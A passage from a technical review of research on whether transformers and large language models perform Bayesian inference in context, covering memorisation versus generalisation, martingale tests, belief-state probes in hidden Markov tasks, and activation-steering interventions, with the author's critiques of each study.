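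The transformers also did better than a blurred version of the memorising predictor, which the researchers built to test whether the networks had stored the list imprecisely. They replaced each stored vector with a Gaussian cloud and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformers' threshold also rose roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, from about 2¹⁴ tasks with eight inputs to 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space densely grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

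Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered the threshold. Making the small network wider or deeper raised it, which suggests that the threshold depends on capacity. Widening the larger network had no effect.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues use a trade-off between loss and complexity to explain why training does not always produce the memorising predictor, even though that predictor has a lower training loss. They studied linear regression, a classification task and a task of predicting the next ball drawn from one of D urns. In all three, networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and networks trained on many tasks behaved like the generalising one. At intermediate task diversity, networks first generalised and then switched to memorising as training went on, a pattern known as transient generalisation.

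Their account applies Bayes' rule a second time, to the choice between the two predictors. Let N be the amount of training. The log-odds of the memorising predictor M against the generalising predictor G are

log-odds = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is the amount by which G's average loss on the training tasks exceeds M's. It acts as evidence for M and accumulates with training. An ideal Bayesian would accumulate this evidence in proportion to N, but the loss of real networks falls as a power of the amount of training, and the exponent 1 − α accounts for this slower learning. ΔK is the extra complexity of M, which acts as a prior against it. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code for each predictor together with the data it needs, and took the size of the smallest file. They raised each size to a power β before taking the difference, to allow for the difficulty of implementing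 a predictor in a transformer. M, the memorising predictor, needs the whole list of tasks, so its file grows with D.

Early in training, N is small and the simpler generalising predictor has the advantage. Later the evidence term grows until it exceeds the complexity term, and the network switches to memorising. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the time of the switch:

N* = (ΔK / (γ ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

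More tasks delay the switch by making the list longer and by bringing the two predictors' losses closer together. The exponent magnifies both effects. If α were 0.5, halving the loss difference would make the switch take four times as long. The formula therefore predicts that the time to the switch grows faster than the number of tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues predicted a transformer's output by converting the log-odds into a probability and averaging the two predictors' outputs, using that probability as the weight. The formula has three free parameters, α, β and γ, which they fitted to 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity. They repeated this for 72 variants of the three tasks. The predictions explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' outputs for regression on average, agreed with 92% of the outputs for classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with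 the outputs for urns. The switch came later when training included more tasks, as predicted, but the last two switches they observed, in runs of up to 10 million steps, deviated from the predicted times.

These fits are impressive for a formula with three parameters, but they cover only sequences from the training tasks and begin after an initial period of training in which neither predictor describes the network well. The weight on each predictor depends on training, not on the prompt. A fully Bayesian observer weighing the two predictors would keep updating that weight while reading the examples, and would quickly drop the memorising predictor if the examples matched no stored task. The formula is best read as a description of what training favours.

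Wurgaft and colleagues dispute a finding of Raventós and colleagues, who reported that regression networks above the threshold only moved towards the generalising predictor. In Wurgaft and colleagues' urn experiments, networks trained on many tasks kept moving slowly towards the memorising one. If this holds generally, the threshold is the number of tasks above which the return to memorising takes longer than the training run. The formula still allows for something close to a real threshold, because the time to the switch approaches infinity as the two predictors' losses become equal.

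Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. Raventós and colleagues measure the distance to each predictor separately and locate the threshold by the distance to ridge regression, while Wurgaft and colleagues combine the two distances into one relative measure. Suppose the predictors are 0.30 apart, and training reduces a network's distance to ridge regression from 0.10 to 0.08 and its distance to the memorising predictor from 0.35 to 0.25. The network is now closer to ridge regression, but on the relative measure it has moved towards the memorising predictor, because that distance fell more.

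The two groups also use the word "Bayesian" differently. Raventós and colleagues consider a network that generalises to be non-Bayesian because it departs from the optimum for its training list. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the same network is Bayesian under the broader prior, and that preferring this prior is reasonable for a learner that penalises complexity. They contrast this with accounts that, in their view, assume a single Bayesian predictor, such as *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora and colleagues, 2024), which studies how performance improves with the number of examples.

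### Posteriors recovered from continuations

The regression networks in these studies output a single number, which limits what we can learn by comparing their predictions with Bayesian ones. Aswadi and colleagues illustrate this with two unknown coefficients and one example, in which both inputs are 1 and the target is 1. The example shows only that the coefficients sum to about 1. Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior has a single peak at (0.5, 0.5). Under a spike-and-slab prior, which makes it likely that a coefficient is close to zero, the posterior puts most of its probability on one coefficient being near 1 and the other near 0, but its mean is still (0.5, 0.5).

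Both posteriors give a mean prediction of 0 for a new example with inputs 1 and −1. But the Gaussian prior makes values near 0 the most likely, while the spike-and-slab prior predicts a value clearly above or below 0.

The method Aswadi and colleagues use to recover an implied posterior is called predictive Monte Carlo. To apply it to regression, they divided the targets into 256 bins and trained the network with log loss. The method has four steps:

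1. Start with a prompt, or with no prompt to recover the prior.
2. Sample the next observation from the network's own forecast, add it to the sequence and repeat. For regression, the researchers draw each new input themselves and the network supplies the target.
3. Estimate the task from the completed sequence, using the share of each colour for urns, least squares for regression and the frequencies of each transition for Markov chains.
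4. Repeat this many times. The spread of the estimates is the network's implied posterior.

If a network puts all its probability on one task, its continuations will all lead to nearly the same estimate. If it splits the probability between two tasks, its early samples will shift the probability towards one or the other, and the estimates will form two clusters. Because continuations are finite, some spread remains even when the task is certain. For regression, Aswadi and colleagues extended prompts from eight examples to 64, which leaves a standard error of roughly 0.07 in each coefficient.

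They trained two-layer transformers on each kind of task and varied the number of training tasks. With four or eight tasks, the recovered priors matched the training lists. On prompts from the training tasks, the recovered posteriors matched those of the memorising predictor. The match was looser for Markov chains, where each task has 90 free parameters. The reference posterior for the chains also leaves out the evidence from the first token, one of only eight pieces of evidence in an eight-token prompt.

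As the number of tasks increased, the recovered posteriors moved from the memorising reference to the generalising one in all three families. Transient generalisation also appeared, with 32 tasks for urns and regression and eight for Markov chains. This is useful confirmation because the posterior's spread, as well as its mean, can be recovered from these networks. Aswadi and colleagues trained each network with only one random seed, so it is unclear how much the transitions vary between runs.

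For urns, the change with task diversity appeared in the recovered posterior but not in the network's predictions over the 16-token prompt. Aswadi and colleagues note that the network behaves more like the memorising predictor early in a sequence. But the posterior is recovered from continuations that extend the sequence to 255 tokens, so it also reflects how the network behaves much later, and may not describe any belief the network represents at token 16.

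On regression prompts from new tasks, the posterior recovered from the network trained on eight tasks matched neither reference. The network may have followed another rule, or the method may have failed. Predictive Monte Carlo assumes that the network's continuations behave, at least in the long run, as if their order did not matter (or, for Markov chains, as if only the first token and the transition counts did). Aswadi and colleagues did not verify this assumption for their networks, and say that no practical test exists. Agreement with a known posterior would support the result even without such a test, but here there was no agreement, so the two explanations cannot be distinguished.

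### The martingale property

Researchers do not know the prior of a large language model, so they cannot calculate a reference posterior for it in the same way. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) instead tests for a property that Bayesian predictions have under every prior when the data are exchangeable. Data are exchangeable when every ordering of the same observations is equally probable, as with tosses of a single coin.

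A sequence of forecasts that does not drift on average is called a martingale. For coin tosses, this property means that the forecast for the next toss must equal the forecast for any later toss. Suppose an observer starts out believing that all biases of the coin are equally likely, then sees heads, heads, tails. The forecast for heads on the fourth toss is 0.6. To forecast the fifth toss, the observer averages over the two possible results of the fourth. With probability 0.6 it lands heads and the forecast rises to 0.667, and with probability 0.4 it lands tails and the forecast falls to 0.5. The average is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, which equals the forecast for the fourth toss.

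Imagined tosses contain no new information about the coin, which is why they should not change the forecast on average. The following table compares several rules:

| Rule | Forecast after heads, heads, tails | After another head | After another tail | Average of the last two, weighted by the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, any bias possible | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Bayesian, coin A or coin B | 0.635 | 0.722 | 0.484 | 0.635 |
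| Laplace's rule with the latest toss counted twice | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.429 | 0.571 |
| Laplace's rule with the odds squared | 0.692 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.708 |
| Bayesian, source known to switch sides 90% of the time | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.180 |

The third rule violates the property because it depends on order. The fourth ignores order but adjusts its predictions too much in response to the evidence, so they also drift when its own samples are fed back to it. The last rule gives the correct forecast for a source whose tosses are not exchangeable.

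Falck and colleagues illustrate why such violations matter in practice with a drug company that, halfway through a trial, uses a language model to simulate the remaining patients. If the model's forecasts drift as it conditions on patients it has already simulated, the company's conclusion could depend on how many patients it simulates, even though the simulation adds no data. Falck and colleagues call this effect "introspective hallucination".

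### Tests on language models

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current ones. The researchers gave each model a series of independent observations from a known source, had it generate many continuations and applied three tests.

The first test checks whether the average of the generated values stays constant along the continuation. The second checks whether the relation between two generated values depends on the distance between them. For a coin with a uniform prior, after heads, heads, tails, the probability that the next two tosses are both heads is 0.4, and it is the same for any two later tosses. For both tests, Falck and colleagues ran the same procedure on a Bayesian model with a nearly flat prior and checked whether the language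 model's result fell within the Bayesian model's 95% range. The choice of prior made almost no difference. For coin tosses, switching from a prior that treats all biases alike to one that strongly favours tails moved the range by only about 0.0001.

| Data | Observations in the prompt | Length of continuation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses with a heads probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range, except GPT-4 at 0.3 and 0.5 |
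| The same coin tosses | 50 | 100 | More frequent deviations |
| Gaussian numbers with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear deviations in every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Written records of a symptom and a disease | 80 | 40 | Deviations in both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

GPT-3.5 also deviated from the Bayesian model with other Gaussian settings. On coin tosses, the larger GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, additional training to follow requests, may be responsible.

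The deviations in long continuations are the least surprising, because a model with a small chance of leaving the task at each step will probably leave it eventually. With a 1% chance per step, the probability is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues therefore kept most continuations short and removed outliers, so the failures on Gaussian numbers and medical records are stronger evidence than those on long series of tosses.

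The third test checks whether uncertainty shrinks at the right rate. The researchers estimated the coin's bias from each continuation, as in predictive Monte Carlo, and measured the spread of the middle half of the estimates. If the continuations grow along with the prompt, a Bayesian model's spread falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations in the prompt. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen little data. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate but did not match it exactly.

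### What a violation refutes

Falck and colleagues conclude that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian. Their argument is valid for a model that treats the observations as exchangeable, because no prior over the coin's bias can produce a drifting forecast. But a model could also perform Bayesian inference over sources for which the order of observations matters.

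The source that switches sides 90% of the time is an extreme example. After a tail, an observer who knows this source forecasts heads with probability 0.9 for the next toss and 0.18 for the one after. These forecasts are exactly right, but they violate the martingale property, which requires both tosses to have the same forecast. This requirement goes beyond correct conditioning. Any model that generates one token at a time defines a probability for every possible sequence, so its forecast for a later toss always equals the probability-weighted average of the forecasts it would make after each possible outcome of the tosses in between.

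Falck and colleagues could reply that their data were independent by design, and that a good Bayesian would notice this. After 50 tosses of a fair coin, an observer would have rejected a source that switches 90% of the time, but weaker patterns are much harder to exclude. If the alternative is a source that switches 60% of the time, 50 tosses of a fair coin shift the odds toward the fair coin by a factor of only about 2.7 on average. An observer who initially expected mild alternation, perhaps from reading sequences that people had made up, could therefore still expect it. After seeing a head, that observer would give heads a probability of 0.40 on the next toss and 0.52 on the one after that.

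The hidden Markov account of Xie and colleagues also allows violations. Their ideal language model is exactly Bayesian, but over documents in which token order matters, so the examples it generates when it continues a prompt by itself are not guaranteed to be exchangeable.

This defence leaves the claim that the model is Bayesian without content if a defender may choose the prior after seeing the violation. Any set of forecasts, however strange, is correct for some source, since one can define the source by the forecasts. To give the claim content, someone would have to propose a particular family of order-dependent sources and predict the size and direction of the drift on new data. For example, a prior that favours mild alternation would produce forecasts that oscillate briefly and then settle, rather than drift steadily over 100 tosses.

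*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* replies that positional encodings make a transformer's forecasts depend on the order of the data, but that the forecasts are close to Bayesian when averaged over all orderings. The rule that counts the latest toss twice shows how this could work. It gives heads a probability of 0.5 after heads, heads, tails and 0.667 when the tail comes earlier. The average over the three possible orderings is 0.611, close to the Bayesian 0.6, but any single ordering still gives 0.5 or 0.667.

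Averaging over orderings would not correct a rule that overreacts to the evidence, such as the one that squares the odds. This kind of error may be relevant to TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network that makes predictions for real tables. Aswadi and colleagues report in their review of these tests that Nagler and Rügamer (2025) found violations of the martingale property in TabPFN. Such networks have no positional encodings for their examples and are trained on exchangeable data, so order effects or a learned assumption that order matters are unlikely to explain the violations. More likely, the network approximates the Bayesian forecast imperfectly.

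According to the same review, Ng and colleagues found that TabPFN departs even from a weaker version of the property, which requires only that the drift eventually vanish. Yet the posteriors they recovered from its continuations were stable, and their uncertainty intervals contained the true value nearly as often as they should. Fortini and colleagues tested another relaxed version, which limits the total drift, but their results for TabPFN were inconclusive because the test requires so many simulated continuations. Their later checks of a still weaker condition were positive for a small transformer trained on coin tosses but again inconclusive for TabPFN.

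## Posterior beliefs read from activations

Several research groups have tested whether networks represent a posterior internally by training small networks on data for which they could calculate the exact posterior, then looking for it in the activations.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

Shai, Marzen and colleagues did this with hidden Markov models in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). In these models, an unobserved state can change from step to step and influences each token. The two-coin example is a special case in which the state never changes. If someone could secretly swap the coins between tosses, the observer would have to track which coin is in use. The observer's belief state is the posterior over the current state, given the tokens so far.

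Their main example, a process called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C, each typical of one state. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. The new state then produces its own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. After each token, an exact observer updates in two steps:

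1. Carry the old belief forward through the possible transitions.
2. Multiply each state's probability by the probability that it produces the observed token, then rescale.

An observer who starts with equal probabilities and sees A has the belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Carrying this belief forward to the next token gives (0.773, 0.114, 0.114). If that token is also A, the belief becomes (0.975, 0.013, 0.013). If it is B, the belief becomes (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

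Because the three probabilities sum to one, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. With more states, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape called a simplex. The beliefs that follow from all possible Mess3 sequences form a fractal in the triangle.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict Mess3 tokens. They then ran it on every sequence of up to ten tokens and used linear regression to predict the exact belief b from the activation a:

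b ≈ Wa + c

The probe's output reproduced the fractal. Its mean squared error was 0.0004, a typical error of about 0.02 in a probability. Training the probe on only 20% of the sequences and testing it on the rest gave a similar fit. Shuffling the beliefs among the sequences made the probe map everything to the centre of the triangle. The probe's error also fell as the network trained, along with the network's loss.

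For Mess3, however, the belief and the forecast contain the same information. The probability that the next token is A is always 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of the first state, and the same holds for B and C with the other two states. A probe on the last layer may therefore be reading only the forecast.

A second process helps separate belief states from next-token forecasts. It produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same, and then starts again. An observer who knows the next bit is the first random one gives 1 a probability of 0.5, and so does an observer who knows it is the second, but their forecasts differ one token later. This process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token forecast.

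In this case, the probe failed on each layer alone and succeeded only when Shai and colleagues gave it the activations of all the layers together. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) but were a poor match for distances between the forecasts (R² = 0.31). The network therefore retains information that its next forecast does not require. But the regression was fitted to the beliefs, so the R² of 0.95 mostly measures how well the probe works. The combined activations also give the probe at least 256 inputs, while there are only 2,046 strings of up to ten bits. Since no single layer contains the whole belief, a component that reads one layer at one position could not use it.

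Training need not produce a linear representation. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the random-bit task perfectly, even though its belief states can't be read linearly. Their finding of a linear representation in trained transformers is therefore evidence about what training tends to produce. They also say they had not tested whether the network contains a circuit for Bayesian updating.

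In each experiment, all training sequences came from one hidden Markov model, so the network could store the transition probabilities in its weights and only had to infer the current state. In-context learning also requires inferring which process generated the prompt. Shai and colleagues expect belief states to appear during in-context learning too, but these experiments do not test that.

### What an untrained network already contains

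Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, ran a similar probe on two-layer transformers and added two controls, an untrained transformer and a simple record of the last four tokens. The data came from hidden Markov models with four states. X varied how clearly the tokens reveal the state, and measured the KL divergence between the exact beliefs and the ones recovered by each probe:

| How clearly tokens reveal the state | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Last four tokens |
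|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The trained network's activations were not reliably better at predicting the posterior belief than the untrained network's, and the last four tokens predicted it at least as well as either. The belief depends mostly on recent tokens, and an untrained network's activations also contain information about them.

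These results do not overturn those of Shai and colleagues, whose probe improved as training went on. X stopped training once a network's loss was within 0.02 nats of the Bayesian minimum, so its networks may have represented beliefs less precisely. The results still show that a high probe score is weak evidence by itself. When the tokens revealed the state clearly, X's trained networks reached an R² of 0.925, which would look like strong evidence without the controls.

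### Bayesian updating in parallel

The exact update is sequential because the effect of each token depends on the belief before it, whereas an attention head adds up contributions from all positions at once. For a coin that never changes, a sum is enough because log-likelihoods add. When the state changes, the observer alternates between multiplying probabilities by likelihoods and mixing them through the transitions. Mixing is linear in the probabilities, but multiplication becomes addition only in their logarithms, so neither scale turns the whole calculation into a sum of separate contributions from each token.

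Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single attention layer could compute instead. They start from the belief before any token, π, which is 1/3 for each state in Mess3. Each token then contributes a correction, calculated as if it were the only token observed:

constrained belief at position d = π + Σ [P(state at d, given token s alone) − π]

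The sum runs over all positions s up to d. In Mess3, the correction has a simple form. If x is the probability of moving to each particular other state, one transition multiplies the difference between any belief and π by

ζ = 1 − 3x

A token n steps back therefore contributes ζⁿ times the correction it would contribute if it were the latest token.

One of the settings they studied has x = 0.15, and each state produces its own token with probability 0.6. Here ζ is 0.55, and the latest token, if it is A, contributes (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). The constrained update then compares with the exact one as follows:

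| Tokens so far | Exact belief | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 |
| A, A | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.747, 0.127, 0.127 |
| A, B | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0.347, 0.527, 0.127 |
| A, A, A | 0.788, 0.106, 0.106 | 0.827, 0.086, 0.086 |
| a long run of A | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 | 0.926, 0.037, 0.037 |

The approximation is good when each token carries little information, but the corrections overshoot when tokens are more informative. In the version of Mess3 that Shai and colleagues used, two A tokens would give the first state a constrained "probability" of 1.289.

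The theory predicts that, in a trained network, attention to a given token falls by a factor of ζ with each step, whatever the tokens are. The value vectors should point towards the three corners of the triangle, one for each token. The value vector at the first position should also be shorter than the others, because attention at the second position is divided between only two tokens and the shorter vector compensates for the large weight on the first.

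Piotrowski and colleagues found all three patterns in one-layer transformers. After the attention layer, the activations formed a fractal that resembled the constrained beliefs rather than the exact ones. The match was close when each state produced its own token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually worsened outside that range. The theory also predicted the direction of the token embeddings, but with the wrong sign for the first two positions.

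The most convincing test uses values of x above 1/3, where ζ is negative. The process then tends to leave its current state, so evidence for a state at one step is evidence against it at the next. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head should not be able to compute corrections that alternate in sign. Transformers with one head did predict worse and represented the beliefs incompletely. With two heads, the network learned value vectors pointing in opposite directions, and the heads' combined attention patterns produced the predicted alternation.

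This theory comes closer to identifying a circuit than a probe does, because it derives the attention pattern and value vectors from the data-generating process. But the head may not represent probabilities in any distinctive sense, since the constrained belief is also a count of each token that gives less weight to older occurrences, and such a count would be useful to any predictor of this data. The evidence for the theory is how well it predicts the rate at which that weight decays and the need for a second head.

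The MLP then has to turn the constrained beliefs into exact ones. In the table, for instance, it would have to map 0.926 to 0.818. Its output closely resembled the exact fractal, but Piotrowski and colleagues describe this step only as a smooth, nonlinear warping and do not explain how the MLP performs it. In the version published at the ICML conference, they also studied deeper transformers, in which later layers refine the beliefs.

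### Wind tunnels for Bayesian inference

The "Bayesian wind tunnels" of Agarwal and colleagues are tasks with a known posterior and far too many possible latent tasks to memorise. The first is to infer a one-to-one mapping, or bijection, between 20 symbols from pairs shown one at a time. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings. If the kth input is new, every output not yet seen is equally likely, so the exact forecast has log₂(21 − k) bits of uncertainty. This falls from 4.32 bits for the first input to 1 bit for the nineteenth.

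The second is the hidden Markov task in which a header gives each sequence's own transition and emission probabilities, here for five states and five symbols. Because these probabilities differ between sequences, the network needs a general updating procedure.

The average error in the entropy of the forecasts was 0.003 bits for a six-layer transformer on bijections and 0.000075 bits for a nine-layer transformer on hidden Markov models. Agarwal and colleagues had trained the second transformer on sequences of 20 observations, and its error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 observations and 0.029 bits at 50. Renaming the hidden states made almost no difference to its accuracy.

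The error grew smoothly, without a jump at the training length, which Agarwal and colleagues take as strong evidence for a recursive algorithm that works at any position. But a nine-layer transformer can pass a belief from one position to the next only about nine times, so it cannot carry out 50 exact updates in sequence this way. It more likely relies on recent observations or combines evidence in parallel, as in the constrained update. In randomly drawn hidden Markov models, old observations usually lose their influence quickly, so such a shortcut could be very accurate.

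Several details make the headline figures less certain:

- **The bijection error.** The paper gives it as 0.003 bits in one place and 0.007 in its comparison of architectures.
- **The hidden Markov error.** In the same comparison, a transformer of almost the same size had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times the headline figure.
- **The hidden Markov output.** The paper describes the network's target as the posterior over hidden states in one passage and as the next observation in another. If it is the posterior, training supplied the quantity that the network was supposed to discover.
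- **The distance between distributions.** On the hidden Markov task, the paper reports an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018. A standard inequality limits the second figure to 0.0074 if the first is correct.

Entropy is also insensitive to small errors near an even split. When two outputs remain, a forecast of 53% and 47% has an entropy only 0.003 bits below the correct value. Still, these uncertainties do not change the broad result that the transformers came close to the Bayesian forecast.

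### Results for other architectures

Agarwal and colleagues added a recall task, in which the network reads 16 pairs of symbols and then has to give the partner of a symbol from one of them. They compared transformers with Mamba, LSTMs and plain MLPs that received the whole context as a single input:

| Network | Bijection error (bits) | Hidden Markov error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
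| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

They conclude that Bayesian inference involves three separate abilities: accumulating evidence, carrying beliefs through a changing state, and retrieving stored items by content. In their view, transformers have all three, Mamba has the first two, and LSTMs have only the first. This is a useful summary of the table, but they acknowledge that other training methods might narrow the gaps between architectures.

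Mamba, which does not use attention, had half the transformer's error on the hidden Markov task, the harder of the two inference tests. Its last-layer activations formed five clusters, one per hidden state, but a linear probe on that layer explained only 40% of the variance in the posterior's entropy. A network can therefore make nearly Bayesian predictions even when a linear probe recovers its uncertainty poorly.

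### The proposed three-stage mechanism

Based on several observations, Agarwal and colleagues propose that the transformer sets up a space of hypotheses in its first layer (layer 0), eliminates hypotheses in the middle layers, and refines its confidence in the late layers.

Removing any whole layer of the bijection network increased the error more than tenfold. Removing one particular head in layer 0 harmed performance much more than removing any other head. The key vectors in layer 0 were close to perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.052, which Agarwal and colleagues interpret as a separate axis for each hypothesis. In deeper layers, the queries aligned more closely with a small subset of the keys.

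During the last third of training, the attention patterns barely changed, but the forecasts became more accurate. Over the same period, the attention outputs for low-uncertainty cases spread from a tight cluster into a smooth curve ordered by entropy. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the network first learns where to send information and then how to encode it precisely.

On the hidden Markov task, a variant trained without attention in the top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at the training length, but 0.555 bits at 30 observations and 1.79 bits at 50. Attention in the late layers therefore matters much more for longer sequences than for training-length ones.

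Agarwal and colleagues also used probes to find where the numerical part of the update happens. For each attention or MLP block, they trained a linear probe to read the posterior's entropy from the residual stream before the block, then applied the same probe after it. The MLPs reduced the probe's error the most. From this, the researchers conclude that MLPs perform most of the numerical update, while attention mainly routes information. If so, it would be misleading to say that attention performs the Bayesian inference. This split would still fit the hand-built circuits, in which MLPs rescale what attention has gathered. The result is hard to assess because the figure's caption describes both negative and positive values as improvements.

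### A simpler explanation for the bijection results

A transformer can solve the bijection task without representing any mapping. A single attention head can average the outputs seen so far, each represented by a 1 in its own coordinate. In that average, the coordinate of each seen output is 1/3 after three pairs and 1/18 after 18 pairs. Multiplying by −200 gives the seen outputs logits of −67 and −11, while the unseen outputs have logits of 0. The softmax then divides almost all the probability equally among the unseen outputs, as Bayes' rule requires.

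This circuit only keeps a list of used outputs and does not need several layers to eliminate hypotheses. Its existence means that accurate forecasts on this task are not evidence for the three-stage mechanism, though it does not show that the trained network uses this circuit.

The paper states that inputs never repeat within a sequence, but it also reports results for repeated inputs. This inconsistency matters because distinct keys for different inputs would help only if inputs repeat; otherwise, the identity of the current input is irrelevant to the forecast. With repeated inputs, distinct keys would help the network look up the earlier answer, but this is ordinary retrieval and does not require the keys to represent hypotheses.

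The keys may not be unusually perpendicular either. Agarwal and colleagues report an average absolute cosine of 0.052 between keys, compared with 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions, a reduction of 37%. But the average absolute cosine between random directions in d dimensions is approximately √(2/(πd)), which is 0.058 for d = 192, so the reduction is only about 10%. For the hidden Markov network, they report 0.061 against a random baseline of 0.079. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, for which the formula gives 0.050, so its keys would be less perpendicular than random ones. These comparisons assume that the keys have as many dimensions as the residual stream. If they measured the keys within single heads, which have 32 dimensions, the random baseline would be 0.141 and the keys would be much more perpendicular than chance. The reported baselines of 0.082 and 0.079 match neither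 calculation.

The curve ordered by entropy has a similar problem. For new inputs in the bijection task, the exact entropy depends only on the position in the sequence, so a network that represents only how many pairs it has read would produce the same ordering. The hidden Markov task would be a better test, because uncertainty there varies between sequences of equal length.

The ablations do not show what the layers or the early head compute, since removing an early component can disrupt everything after it. Also, a tenfold increase from 0.003 bits is only 0.03 bits, so the layers may be making small corrections to a forecast that is already nearly right.

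### Likelihood-ratio tests

In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) studied a task closer to ordinary in-context learning. A two-layer transformer reads 32 labelled points in 16 dimensions and has to classify a new point. Each prompt uses new distributions for the two classes, so the network has to learn them from the examples. If the distributions are known, the best decision depends on the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the new point's probability densities under the two classes. When the classes are equally common, this equals the posterior log-odds of the label.

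In the first version, the classes are two Gaussian clouds of equal spread. Their centres are k + μ and k − μ, where μ has length one, and both vectors change from prompt to prompt. The log-likelihood ratio for a point x is 2μ·(x − k), so the boundary between the classes is flat. In the second version, both clouds are centred at zero but have different standard deviations, σ₀ and σ₁. The ratio then depends on the squared distance from the centre:

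log-likelihood ratio = 8 log(σ₀²/σ₁²) + (|x|²/2)(1/σ₀² − 1/σ₁²)

The network classified 78.3% of points correctly in the first version and 83.0% in the second. An oracle that knew the true distributions reached 84.6% and 84.0%. Chaudhry and Gadkari infer that, in the first version, the network only approximates the right rule.

Even an ideal Bayesian observer would fall short of the oracle, because it has to estimate the distributions from 32 examples. In the first version, the error in the estimate of μ has an expected squared length of about 0.5, compared with 1 for μ itself. This limits accuracy to roughly 79%, so the network was close to the best possible result. In the second version, each class provides about 256 coordinates for estimating a single variance, so the limit is much closer to the oracle's accuracy.

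Shifts k larger than those in training give better evidence of an approximation. With three times the usual standard deviation, accuracy fell to 64.7%, although a larger shift barely makes the problem harder for a good statistical procedure. In the second version, the network's logits ranked the points almost exactly as the true ratio does (a rank correlation of 0.98), but they levelled off for extreme points and so did not reproduce the posterior log-odds.

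Chaudhry and Gadkari used the logit lens, which applies the final readout to earlier activations. In the first version, the result already correlated with the true ratio in the intermediate layers. In the second, it showed almost no correlation until the final output. They also measured how well each first-layer head's output aligned with the direction that determines the answer. Some heads had cosine similarities above 0.7 in the first version, but all were below 0.26 in the second.

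Chaudhry and Gadkari suggest that heads contribute directly to the answer when the boundary is flat, and that the first layer computes intermediate quantities, such as squared lengths, when it is curved. This is plausible, since squaring requires a nonlinear step. But the logit lens only detects information that already points in the direction of the answer, so it could miss squared lengths that are present earlier. They describe their internal evidence as correlational and leave interventions to future work.

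### From reading a belief to changing it

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the directions found by a probe affect the output of the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues had trained. They moved the activations along these directions to produce a chosen belief, then compared the network's forecast with the correct forecast for that belief.

An ordinary regression probe read the beliefs almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.000095, but moving the activations along its directions had virtually no effect. The explanation lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each principal direction of variation in the activations, the weight is

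weight = covariance with the belief / (variance of the activations + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples. Ordinary regression has λ = 0, so a direction in which the activations barely vary can receive an enormous weight because of a tiny correlation. One such direction accounted for 91.5% of the probe's squared weight, although its variance was about 10⁻¹⁸, small enough to be rounding error.

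Emneby and colleagues then used ridge regression, in which a positive λ limits these weights, and chose the λ whose directions steered the network best. This probe read the beliefs about 40 times less accurately, but its directions changed the forecasts largely as they should, and the average squared error after an intervention fell from 0.214 to 0.002. The first probe therefore failed because of a fault in the probe itself, and the network's output does depend on a direction related to the belief.

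*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with data from two interacting agents, each with its own hidden state. The transformer represented its beliefs about the two agents in separate parts of the residual stream. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, the forecast moved about 98% of the way to the correct one for the new combination. The method did not work well for every process they tried.

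These interventions show more than a probe can, but they don't show how the network uses the belief. Emneby and colleagues edited the activations immediately before the final linear map to the logits, where changing the belief in a Mess3 network is equivalent to changing the forecast.

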